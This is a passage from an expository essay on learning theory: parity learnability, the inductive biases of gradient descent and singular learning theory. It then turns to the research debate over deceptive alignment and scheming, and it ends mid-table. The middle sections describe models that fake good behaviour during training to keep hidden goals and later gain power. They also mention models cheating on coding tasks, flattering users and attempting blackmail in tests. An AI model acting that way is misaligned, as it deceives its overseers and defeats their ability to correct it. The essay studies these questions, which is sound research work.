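Abbe and Sandon also proved a result that seems to contradict the results above. Suppose some algorithm can learn a task from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, meaning that both grow no faster than some fixed power of d. Then some network of polynomial size, with suitable starting weights, can learn the task almost as accurately through *stochastic gradient descent*, in which each step uses one example or a small batch. Parity is such a task, so stochastic gradient descent can learn it.

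Abbe and Sandon's network works like a computer. Some parts carry out fixed calculations with weights that do not change during training. Other parts serve as memory, because the network is designed so that each training step changes particular weights in a planned way. The network can therefore run any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Its starting weights do not contain the hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon could also build one network for all tasks learnable within a given limit on time and examples.

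They contrast this with a negative theorem about full gradient descent, which averages over all possible inputs at each step. The two theorems rest on different conditions:

| Condition | Parity is learnable | Parity is not learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Network and starting weights | Specially constructed | Any network of polynomial size, with any starting weights |
| Data used at each step | One example | The average over all inputs |
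| Noise added to the weights | None, or a small amount | At least an exponentially small amount |
| Number of steps | Polynomial in d | Fewer than 2<sup>d/10</sup> |

The negative theorem also limits the size of the steps and gradients, and it holds once d is large enough. The difference between the theorems comes from access to single examples. Each example gives an exact equation about the hidden subset, but averaging mixes these equations until almost no information about the subset remains. Noise does not explain the difference, because the constructed network tolerates more of it than full gradient descent does.

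Most developers use batches of many examples, which fall between these extremes. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that what training can learn then depends on numerical precision. In their results, b is the number of examples in a batch and ρ is the precision of the gradient, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. If b × ρ is below 1/8, a suitable network can still imitate any learning algorithm. If b is far larger than log(d)/ρ², training can do no more than a *statistical query* algorithm, which receives only approximate averages over the data and cannot learn parity. At a precision of 1/1,024, the first result applies to batches of fewer than 128 examples and the second to batches far larger than a million. The theorems do not settle what happens at sizes in between.

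Abbe and Sandon's positive theorem establishes that one learning algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, can learn everything that is efficiently learnable. But a development method also includes the choice of architecture and starting weights, and to make stochastic gradient descent solve parity, Abbe and Sandon had to choose ones that nobody would use in practice. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that development methods place no constraint on the result.

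Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call this network "highly synthetic" and prove a limit on training more ordinary ones. Earlier proofs usually added noise to the gradients, but theirs covers plain stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The task is to learn sin(u·x), where x is a list of d random numbers and u is an unknown direction. Other algorithms can learn such functions efficiently, but when stochastic gradient descent trains a two-layer network with small steps, the loss stays almost exactly where it started for at least exp(d<sup>1/3</sup>) steps, with high probability. This holds even if every hidden unit computes a sine, so that a single unit could match the target.

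The failure happens because the updates are mostly noise. The weights move at random, and a random direction in a space with many dimensions almost never lines up with u. The guarantee is weak for small problems and very strong for large ones, since exp(d<sup>1/3</sup>) is about 22,000 when d is 1,000 and about 10<sup>43</sup> when d is a million. The theorem also applies only above an unspecified minimum d.

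### Starting weights, order and intermediate steps

Parity can become learnable after much smaller changes than building a special-purpose network. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) changed only the starting weights, keeping the same two-layer network and noisy gradient descent. They studied the parity of all d bits, with each bit written as −1 or +1. Training learns this task in a polynomial number of steps if each starting weight in the hidden layer is randomly −1 or +1, but needs exponential time if the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

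The reason is that a hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. When all the inputs and weights are −1 or +1, this total gives the number of inputs that differ in sign from their weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of the input, so the next layer only has to combine the totals. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the total no longer gives a clear count. Training from starting weights of −1 and +1 still works if the developer perturbs each weight by about 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, but not if the perturbation is a large enough constant.

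The order of the examples can matter too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) considers a dataset of strings of +1s and −1s. Most are dense, with about as many −1s as +1s, and a few are sparse, with mostly +1s. The answer is −1 if a fixed set of hidden positions contains an odd number of −1s, and +1 otherwise. No single bit is correlated with the answer in the dense examples, but each bit in a hidden position is in the sparse ones. If there are six hidden positions and 10% of the bits in the sparse examples are −1, the covariance with the answer is about 0.12 for each bit in a hidden position and zero for every other bit. A network that sees the sparse examples first can therefore find the hidden positions one by one, and then learn to combine them from the whole dataset.

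A two-layer network trained on the sparse examples first learns any parity over a fixed number of positions in about d steps. If the data arrive in random order and sparse examples make up less than 1/d<sup>4</sup> of them, networks of similar size need at least about d² steps to learn parities over six or more positions. So the order of the same data can determine whether a network learns the parity in a given number of steps.

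The conditions for this proof are far from normal practice. The faster method trains one layer at a time. The limit on the slower method applies to noisy gradient descent with batches of at least about d<sup>8</sup> examples, which is 10<sup>16</sup> when d is 100 bits. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi could not prove a similar limit for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, although in their experiments ordering the examples helped in a wider range of settings.

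Developers can also add intermediate answers to the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer learning parities over k hidden positions, where k grows in proportion to the length of the input. They build on a theorem by Kim and Suzuki, which shows that without intermediate answers, a gradient method with a polynomial number of examples and steps may do no better than chance if the small errors in its gradients are the worst possible. Huang and colleagues then break the task into a tree. For eight positions, the network first computes the parity of each of four pairs, then combines these into two results, and finally into one.

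At first, the training data include all these intermediate results, a written "chain of thought". The developer then removes them one level at a time, so that the network has to compute more internally. After log<sub>2</sub> k stages (three for eight positions), the network gives the right answer directly. Someone who saw only the finished network would not see the written steps it depended on during training.

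The developer must already know the subset to write the intermediate answers, so this technique does not discover an unknown one. The proof also relies on a fixed rule for combining pairs, a specially designed attention pattern and rounding of the weights after each step. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports the general idea with a different kind of result, an upper bound on the error for the parity of all the bits. The bound grows exponentially with input length when the transformer must answer in one pass, but only linearly when it learns to write out the steps.

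### Choosing between solutions that fit equally well

In the parity problem, training fails to find a solution. In other cases, training can reach several solutions that fit the data equally well, and the method's inductive bias determines which one it finds. The formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, which favours simpler solutions, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. The formula's derivation shows what "simpler" means.

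Bayesian inference gives each setting of the weights a probability that falls exponentially with its total loss on the data. The probability of a region U of possible weights is proportional to the sum over everything in it:

Z(U) = ∫<sub>U</sub> exp(−n ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw

As before, n is the number of examples and ℓ the average loss, while φ(w) is the probability assigned to w before seeing any data. Weights contribute little if their loss is much more than 1/n above the lowest in the region. The total therefore depends on how low the loss gets, and on how much of the region lies within about 1/n of that minimum. If this volume shrinks like n<sup>−λ</sup>, then apart from smaller terms

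−log Z(U) ≈ n ℓ(u) + λ(u) log n

where u is the best solution in the region. The number λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and a lower value means a broader valley in the loss. Subtracting the same expression for a second region gives the formula for their relative probability.

A model with only one weight might have two solutions with the same minimum loss. Near the first, the loss rises as the square of the weight's distance from the solution, and near the second, as the fourth power. With 10,000 examples, the loss stays within 1/10,000 of its minimum if the weight is within 0.01 of the first solution or within 0.1 of the second. The second range is ten times as wide, so Bayesian inference makes the second solution about ten times as probable. This matches the values of λ, which are 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second, because their difference of 1/4 gives a ratio of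 10,000<sup>1/4</sup>, or 10.

The shape of the loss favors the broader solution, even if nobody chooses it. That shape depends on the architecture and the training data. Two developers using the same learning rule could therefore get different solutions, even if both solutions fitted both datasets perfectly.

More data can make a complex solution more probable or less, depending on how well it fits compared with a simpler one. Suppose the simple solution has a loss that is 0.01 higher and a λ that is 10 lower. Bayesian inference then favours the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples and the complex one after that, so developers who want the complex solution can get it by collecting more data. But if both solutions fit equally well, more data of the same kind only makes the simple one more probable. To get the complex one, the developers would need examples on which the two solutions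 give different answers.

There is some evidence that real training behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that had to work out a linear relationship from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. The number of training steps had an effect like n's in the formula, so stopping earlier would have produced a different kind of network.

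In the parity problem, however, training can depart far from the Bayesian ideal. Given enough examples, Bayesian inference would favour a network that computes the hidden parity over one that guesses, because guessing has a much higher loss, but gradient descent may never find a network that computes it.

### How much carries over to large language models

None of these theorems can predict what a particular large language model will fail to learn. One reason is that ordinary data contain partial clues, while random parities contain almost none. Abbe and Sandon expect images to be easier to learn from for this reason. Recognising an object is related to recognising whether the picture was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left corner is blue, so a network can improve gradually. Text seems to have similar clues. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which small language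 models first learned which words tend to follow each other, and then longer and more complicated patterns.

The conditions on batches and precision are also hard to apply to real training. Developers of large language models usually combine large batches with low-precision arithmetic, but this arithmetic normally differs from that in the theorem limiting such training to statistical queries. The theorem rounds every gradient to multiples of the same fixed amount, while computers normally store small numbers in finer detail than large ones. The most general theorem from Barzilai and Shamir covers deep networks, including transformers, but it requires the input to have many more dimensions than the first layer has units. It also assumes inputs that resemble random noise and a target that depends on only a few directions.

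A finished system can sometimes solve problems that no realistic amount of training would teach it to answer directly. For example, a language model that can write and run programs could solve a parity problem by Gaussian elimination. The results on intermediate steps may be the most relevant to current practice, since developers train language models to write out their reasoning. But Huang and colleagues proved theirs for one artificial task, with a heavily simplified transformer.

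Singular learning theory covers a wider range of networks and tasks, but nobody has proved that the optimisers used for language models favour the same solutions as Bayesian inference. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model's own actions help determine what data it learns from next, while the formula assumes that the examples come from a fixed source.

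## The dispute over whether training history shapes hidden goals

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, worry that some future models might deliberately pass tests meant to identify harmful systems. If harmful models always passed, the tests could not distinguish them from harmless ones. In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal it holds. If it expects training to change that goal whenever it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well until it can safely stop.

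The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a detailed case for expecting this in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He used an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want to please the child, and some are schemers who want the business for their own purposes and will act like saints until they have it.

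Hubinger distinguished deception from ordinary mistakes that better data can correct. Developers trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. They could expose this mistake by moving the coin. But a deceptive model would have learned that its developers wanted it to collect the coin, and would do so wherever they put it during training. An aligned model would behave the same way, so which model training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

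### What path dependence means

Hubinger didn't think anyone understood these biases well, so he considered two possibilities, high and low path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They divide it into eight properties:

| Property | What high path dependence would look like |
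|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models |
| Sensitivity to the setup | Two developers with slightly different setups get different models |
| Distinct clusters | Models fall into a few separate types instead of varying smoothly |
| Stability of clusters | A model joins one type early in training and stays in it |
| Predictive power of the half-trained model | Inspecting a model midway shows how it will turn out |
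| Sensitivity to early interventions | A small change early in training has a lasting effect |
| Survival of circuits | Parts of the network that form early remain in the finished model |
| No closed-form bias | Predicting the result requires following training step by step, because comparing finished solutions is not enough |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that these properties tend to occur together, but had no proof. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a co-author of *Claude's Constitution*, objected to grouping them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he separates whether repeated runs give different results from whether it matters that training builds a model in small steps. A process could give the same result every time and still miss solutions that it cannot reach gradually. Evolution, for example, seems to have had trouble producing animals with wheels.

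As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited copies of the language model BERT that generalised differently after the same further training, and reinforcement learning runs that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same setup. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited "grokking", in which a network practising arithmetic does badly for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. He also cited Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random weights repeatedly until a network happens to fit the data. Both methods produced a given solution with roughly similar probability.

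As Carlsmith points out, these findings are compatible. Variation between runs does not prove that the training path matters, because drawing weights at random would also produce different models. The path could still matter in grokking, since the algorithm a network settles on could depend on what it had to learn first.

In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, the view that different training runs reach much the same solution. If he was right, small differences between developers would matter less, and the results of checks on a half-trained model would be less reliable because later training could undo them. But the development method would still matter, because the data, the architecture and the general biases of training would determine that solution.

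### Hubinger's case under high path dependence

Hubinger assumed that developers would eventually train models on such varied and difficult examples that only a model that fully understood their objective could perform well. Three kinds of model would then do equally well. He compared them to people who follow the Bible, an analogy he took from Buck Shlegeris:

- An **internally aligned** model has the developers' objective as its own goal, as Jesus shares God's values.
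- A **corrigibly aligned** model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it, as Martin Luther studied the Bible to learn what it required.
- A **deceptively aligned** model has some other goal and follows the objective for strategic reasons, like Blaise Pascal obeying the Bible to avoid hell.

All three begin with *proxies*, rough goals that usually agree with the objective, such as heading for the right side of the screen. The model also builds up knowledge of the world, which eventually includes the fact that it is in training. From there, Hubinger described one route to each kind of model:

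1. **Internal alignment.** Training corrects the proxies until they match the objective perfectly, before the model understands that it is in training. When it later learns this, deception would not improve its performance, so training has no reason to introduce it.
2. **Corrigible alignment.** The model understands the training process while its proxies are still imperfect. Training then replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what the developers want.
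3. **Deceptive alignment.** The model again understands the process before its proxies are perfect, but training turns a proxy into a long-term goal. An agent that cared about coins in the current game now cares about coins for ever. It works out that good performance will let it survive training and get more coins later.

Hubinger thought the first route very unlikely for a complicated objective. Each improvement to a proxy brings less benefit than the last, so training would also improve the model's knowledge of the world. Developers already spend far more computing power on pretraining, which mostly teaches such knowledge, than on fine-tuning, which mostly adjusts goals. So the model would probably understand the objective before its own goals matched it.

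The second route avoids this problem, but the pointer has to pick out the right thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but it may follow a person instead. Similarly, a model might learn to obey a particular person or the instructions in a particular computer file, and training would have to correct each such mistake separately.

The third route requires only a longer time horizon, because the model can already plan. Once it has a long-term goal, it can use everything it has learned about the training objective to improve its performance. Hubinger therefore considered this the shortest and steepest route. He also thought the goal would then stay fixed, since a model with a hidden goal of collecting coins would perform as well in training as one with a hidden goal of collecting stamps.

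Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an objection to that last step. If training performance no longer depends on which long-term goal the model has, the training signal doesn't hold that goal in place. Other pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, could move it from coins to stamps. A model that expected this would have less reason to deceive anyone, because good performance would not protect its goal.

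Hubinger acknowledged that his three routes were simplified and did not cover every possibility. He also guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deception, because predicting text is a simple objective that a model might adopt directly. He was more worried about later stages that reward something complicated, such as human approval.

### Hubinger's case under low path dependence

If the path of training makes little difference, which solution training finds depends on the properties of the finished solutions. Hubinger compared them by simplicity and speed. Simplicity depends on how much information it takes to specify the algorithm in the weights, and speed depends on how much computation the algorithm uses each time it runs.

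To compare simplicity, he imagined a model made up of knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in the goal. An internally aligned model must contain a full description of the objective, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a correct pointer to it. A deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, because it can work out during use how the developers want it to behave. Its advantage in simplicity grows as the objective becomes more complicated.

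Hubinger expressed this advantage in bits. If each extra bit of description halves a solution's probability, a deceptive model that is 10 bits simpler is 1,024 times as probable as an aligned one. He thought developers might overcome a 10-bit advantage with modest changes, while a 10,000-bit advantage could require a fundamentally different way of training. He did not know how large the advantage was.

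A preference for fast algorithms favours the aligned models. A deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should cooperate for now, while an internally aligned model can pursue the objective directly. But Hubinger doubted that developers could rely on this, because a strong preference for speed seemed to make models worse. He cited a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the highest errors on new data.

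This experiment is weak evidence about speed because it varied the networks' size. Hubinger treated size as a limit on computation, but Carlsmith measures an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters needed to encode it. A poor result for the smallest network could therefore be evidence against either speed or this kind of simplicity.

Carlsmith also reached the opposite conclusion about which advantage was larger. He made a rough calculation for a model with a trillion weights:

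- **Savings from a simpler goal.** If the model uses 1% of its weights to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, avoiding one such concept saves about one millionth of its weights, or 0.0001%.
- **Cost of extra reasoning.** If the model can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and needs 10 of them to decide to cooperate, deception uses 0.1% of its available steps.

Deception would use up a share of the model's computing steps 1,000 times larger than the share of its weights that a simpler goal would save. Carlsmith called this a toy calculation, and it doesn't show that deception is 1,000 times less likely, because nobody knows how strongly training favors a given saving in weights or steps. But it gives a reason to doubt Hubinger's assumption that a simpler goal would save enough to matter, especially since every model in the comparison already needs to represent what the developers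 want.

### Why Hubinger wanted to change the training process

Hubinger concluded that gradient descent would produce deceptive models by default whether path dependence was high or low. He called this his best guess and gave no numerical probability. He thought aligned models were also possible, but that ordinary training was less likely to produce them.

More examples of good behaviour would not solve the problem, since Hubinger assumed that all three kinds of model would behave perfectly on any such example. Developers might trick an early deceptive model into revealing itself, but retraining could make it more cautious. He therefore wanted to change the inductive biases. If path dependence is high, developers could use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find and correct bad proxies before the model can hide anything. He also wanted tools that show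 why gradient descent makes each change.

In 2021, Hubinger proposed that developers write a "training story" for any system they plan to build. The first part, the training goal, describes the model they want, including how it should make decisions. The second part, the training rationale, explains why their method would produce that model and not another with the same performance. For the CoinRun agent, "it collects the coin" is not a sufficient training goal, because it does not distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that runs to the right. A precise goal would still need a rationale, such as evidence that moving the coin during training leads the agent to seek it.

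### Could an early understanding of the objective prevent deception?

David Wheaton argued in 2023 that deceptive alignment was less than 1% likely to emerge by default in transformative AI, meaning AI with enormous effects on society. Like Hubinger, he thought the order of events was crucial. He also expected a model to understand its objective early, because pretraining on human text would teach it about following directions and ethics. But he thought this would make alignment easier, because once a model understands well what its developers want, training can simply make that its goal.

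Wheaton also doubted that gradient descent would create long-term goals, because each update improves performance only on the current examples. A slightly longer planning horizon would not be enough to make deception worthwhile, and could distract the model from its immediate task. A very long horizon might help, but training would have to pass through the unhelpful shorter ones first. Similarly, knowing that it is in training would lead a model to deceive only if it already had long-term goals.

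Hubinger and Wheaton therefore disagree about whether, once a model understands the objective, it is easier to point its goal at what the developers want or to extend one of its existing proxies into the distant future. Neither measured this. Wheaton's case is more convincing for models that developers train on short tasks than for those they deliberately train to pursue long-term results, though he expected developers to begin with short tasks.

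Carlsmith agreed that the need for each small step of training to be useful was a serious objection to the idea that training would turn an aligned model into a deceptive one. He also noted that Hubinger had left out models that only want a high reward on the current task. Training could produce one of these instead, and it would perform just as well. But he thought a long-term goal could also arise by chance, or because developers were trying to train the model for long-term projects, and that the model might start to deceive them once it understood its situation.

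In November 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of what he called scheming at about 25%. By this he meant that a model would perform well largely as part of a strategy to gain power for itself or other AIs. His estimate assumed that the model had coherent goals, understood its own situation and had somewhat better than human abilities, and that developers had trained it with present methods on varied, long-term tasks in the real world. Wheaton's figure did not assume that a model already had goals and knew its situation, which explains some of the gap between the two estimates.

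Carlsmith guessed that the path training takes does matter, and that this makes scheming more likely. Since he thought a direct comparison of finished models favoured the honest ones, he expected schemers to arise mainly when a model acquired a suitable goal early and later training failed to change it. On this view, two developers could use the same objective and get models with very different intentions because of what each model learned first.

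### Counting arguments

Carlsmith was concerned partly because many different goals could motivate scheming. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) sets out the common form of *counting arguments*: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. In the case of scheming, there are more possible schemers than honest models because almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to perform well in training, while an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to do so.

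Carlsmith did not think this was enough to conclude that training would probably produce a schemer. He compared it to guessing where someone ate in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio is relevant, but the person may prefer Mexican food. He gave more weight to a "hazy" version, whose only premise is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. On that version, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

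Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work on new data. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, so a function can get all 992 right and give any answers to the other 99,999,008. Almost all functions that fit the training data are useless, but the network learned to add.

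They also described an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who changed the training loss to reward errors on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of them had weights close to those of networks that did well on new data. Ordinary training avoided these bad networks, but training with the changed loss readily produced them with the same architecture.

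Belrose and Pope traced the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities are equally probable without a reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how someone divides the possibilities. For example, "the model schemes or it doesn't" would give scheming a probability of 50%, while a list of possible goals could give it one close to 100%. They also doubted that a network stores a goal in a separate place. If "goal" is only a way of describing patterns in behaviour, there may be no well-defined list of goals to count.

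Several readers replied in the comments that a good counting argument should give some possibilities more weight than others. Hubinger's version counts settings of the network's weights, and many more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one. Singular learning theory does much the same when it compares the volumes of different regions. With this weighting, addition can be more probable than all the useless functions together, and the argument no longer predicts that networks will fail on new data. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the weighting, which is another name for the training method's inductive bias.

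The addition example therefore refutes only the simplest counting argument. It shows that training strongly favours some solutions, but not whether a deceptive model is among them. A deceptive model would also do well on new problems, because it would understand the task and have a reason to perform it. To rule out such models, someone would have to identify a bias that favours good performance on new data and also works against deception.

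Belrose and Pope suggested two reasons to doubt that training would produce a deceptive model. They argued that deception requires long chains of reasoning, while deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. They also argued that deception requires a sudden change of behaviour in response to a subtle sign that the model could escape, while networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. The first reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can carry a long argument from one step to the next. The second applies more generally, but models also learn to respond very differently to small changes in wording when their training rewards it. In February 2024, Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming would emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their criticism of the counting argument for scheming is a reason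 to give that argument less weight, but it does not by itself justify such a low number.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and alien motives

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader claim about present training methods. They argue that the preferences of an advanced AI would be almost certain to conflict with human ones, "no matter how it was trained". Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, summarises their case:

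1. Methods like the present ones will give AIs a tangle of strange motives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What an AI with such motives wants most is a world that humans would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and create what it wants.
4. Therefore, building superintelligence with such methods would lead to a world that is almost worthless to humans.

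Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI's preferences could be so chaotic that training it twice would produce different motives. That would be high path dependence, but they are still confident about the outcome because they think nearly all of the possible motives would be bad. If so, a developer's choice of present-day method could affect what a superintelligence wanted, but knowing the method would be little help in predicting whether it would be safe.

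They support the first step with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them a taste for ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. They consider gradient descent more like human learning, because it adjusts every weight in a network directly. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will predictably condemn it too. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, conclude that "you do get what you train for".

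The point about evolution is a good one, but direct control over the weights does not determine which of several equally good solutions training will find. Upbringing is a reliable guide to how a child will turn out only because people share many biases in how they learn.

Other critics say that the book neglects such biases in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their website that an AI might not pursue what it was trained to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". In a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader replied that this reasoning would also predict failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few percent of training levels was enough to make the agent seek it. The agent learned the intended goal even though many strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

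Another reader replied that unwanted goals would still be far more probable after weighting possible goals by everything known about neural networks. This is a better argument than simple counting, but it needs an estimate of the weights, which the reader did not provide. The CoinRun result is also limited, because the agent was far too simple to understand its training or deceive anyone, but it does show that a small change in the data can determine which goal an agent learns.

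The two sides also interpret the behaviour of existing chatbots differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models cheating on programming tasks, flattering users and attempting blackmail in tests, and see them as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the cases fit human-like motives better. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers train chatbots to be friendly. Carlsmith thinks anyone who treats the bad behaviour as evidence should treat the good behaviour as evidence too. That is fair for ordinary conversations, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model would also behave well.

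Carlsmith also has doubts about the first step of the argument. Evolution could not make early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Language models, by contrast, learn about honesty and helpfulness from human writing before developers try to shape their goals. This makes it easier for those concepts to become part of a model's motives, though a model can understand honesty without caring about it. He still finds it plausible that the motives of present and future models are quite strange.

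Carlsmith's main reply is that strange motives need not lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies most clearly to an AI that pursues its own long-term vision of the world as effectively as possible, since even a small error in that vision could be disastrous. Carlsmith wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, much as an honest person refuses to lie even when lying would be useful. An AI's refusal does not have to work exactly as a human's would. Image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make.

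However, the refusal must hold in every dangerous situation the AI meets, including ones that developers could not safely test. An AI with a long-term task might also look for ways around the refusal. Further training also produces a new system, so tests of the old one may no longer apply. Carlsmith acknowledges that strange motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such an AI to turn down power. He would use early systems of this kind mainly to help find safer ways of building their successors.

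## Experiments that change the optimiser, the random seed or the learning algorithm

The dispute about hidden goals depends largely on the biases of training, which neither side measured. Researchers can measure some of these biases by training many networks on one task and changing only part of the method, such as the optimiser or the random seed. If the finished networks give the same answers to new inputs, that part of the method has little effect on behaviour, at least for inputs of that kind.

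### Training compared with random guessing

A developer could find a network that fits some data without gradient descent, by drawing all the weights at random, checking whether the network answered every training example correctly, and trying again if it did not. This procedure does not favour any network that fits over another. If the resulting networks behaved like those trained by gradient descent, the optimiser would contribute little to the inductive bias.

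*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two procedures on several small tasks. In the main one, networks learned to tell odd numbers from even ones using 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, then labelled 100 new digits from the same collection. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to label 100 digits as odd or even. Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times and counted how often each set of labels came up.

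Random guessing would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches randomly drawn networks exactly if their layers are infinitely wide. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the results for both gradient descent and the estimate of random guessing. The two probabilities for a given labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.9% for gradient descent and 1.6% for the estimate. Other optimisers gave similar results, with slight but measurable differences.

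The original argument could hold if each kind of behaviour were about as common under one method as under another, and this experiment is some of the most direct evidence that this is true of different optimisers. The evidence doesn't extend to architectures, because when Mingard and colleagues added a standard component to an image network, the most accurate labelling became more probable under both procedures. A factor of ten is also the difference between a fault in one system in 1,000 and a fault in one in 100, even though it is tiny on a scale of 10<sup>30</sup>.

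In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues actually carried out the random guessing, which they called "guess and check", on very small training sets. Networks that fitted the data by luck did about as well on new images as trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good performance comes mainly from the architecture.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. They produced 2,000 networks with each procedure, using only 16 training images, to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7:

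| How they found the networks | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from Chiang and colleagues' starting weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight from an unusually wide range, between −1 and 1. Once such a network classified all the training images correctly, its outputs were so large that the loss was almost zero. The gradient nearly vanished, and training stopped before the network improved further. The size of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number does not change which answer gets the highest score.

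Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training made almost all of them more accurate on new images. Widening the networks improved accuracy with gradient descent but not with guess and check, so the improvement came from the optimiser. Adding layers reduced accuracy with guess and check and never improved it with gradient descent, which suggests a bias in the architecture.

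The two experiments' results may differ partly because of the amount of data. Accurate networks trained on 10,000 examples can disagree only a little about ordinary digits, while networks trained on 16 can disagree much more. Peleg and Hein also object that Mingard and colleagues' estimate assumes infinitely wide networks. But they could not repeat their own test with thousands of images, because the chance of labelling every image correctly by coin toss is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and halves with each further image.

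A recent theorem supports the view that architecture does much of the work. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network with W units in each of D layers, and suppose that a smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, could explain the data. They choose the large network's weights at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. With high probability, the resulting network's error rate on new examples is then at most roughly

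w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The small network can fit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these settings take up far more volume than the settings that only memorise the examples. A random choice therefore tends to land on a good solution without any help from the optimiser.

The theorem still allows different optimisers to find different solutions. Two networks that are each wrong on at most 2% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 4%. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the training data.

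### Many networks on a similar path

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks throughout training as well as at the end. They trained networks to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, using 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimiser, starting weights and several other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots.

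For each snapshot, the researchers recorded the probability that the network gave to every class for all 50,000 training images. One set of predictions takes 450,000 numbers to describe, but three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances between snapshots, and 50 captured 98%. Some networks had first learned random labels, which gave them very unusual starting points, but even these soon followed the same path as the others.

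Architecture made the most difference to a network's path, followed by the optimiser and batch size. The differences between architectures were larger on new images, where three dimensions captured 63% of the pattern. Median error rates also varied widely:

| Architecture | Error on training images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.5% | 39.7% |
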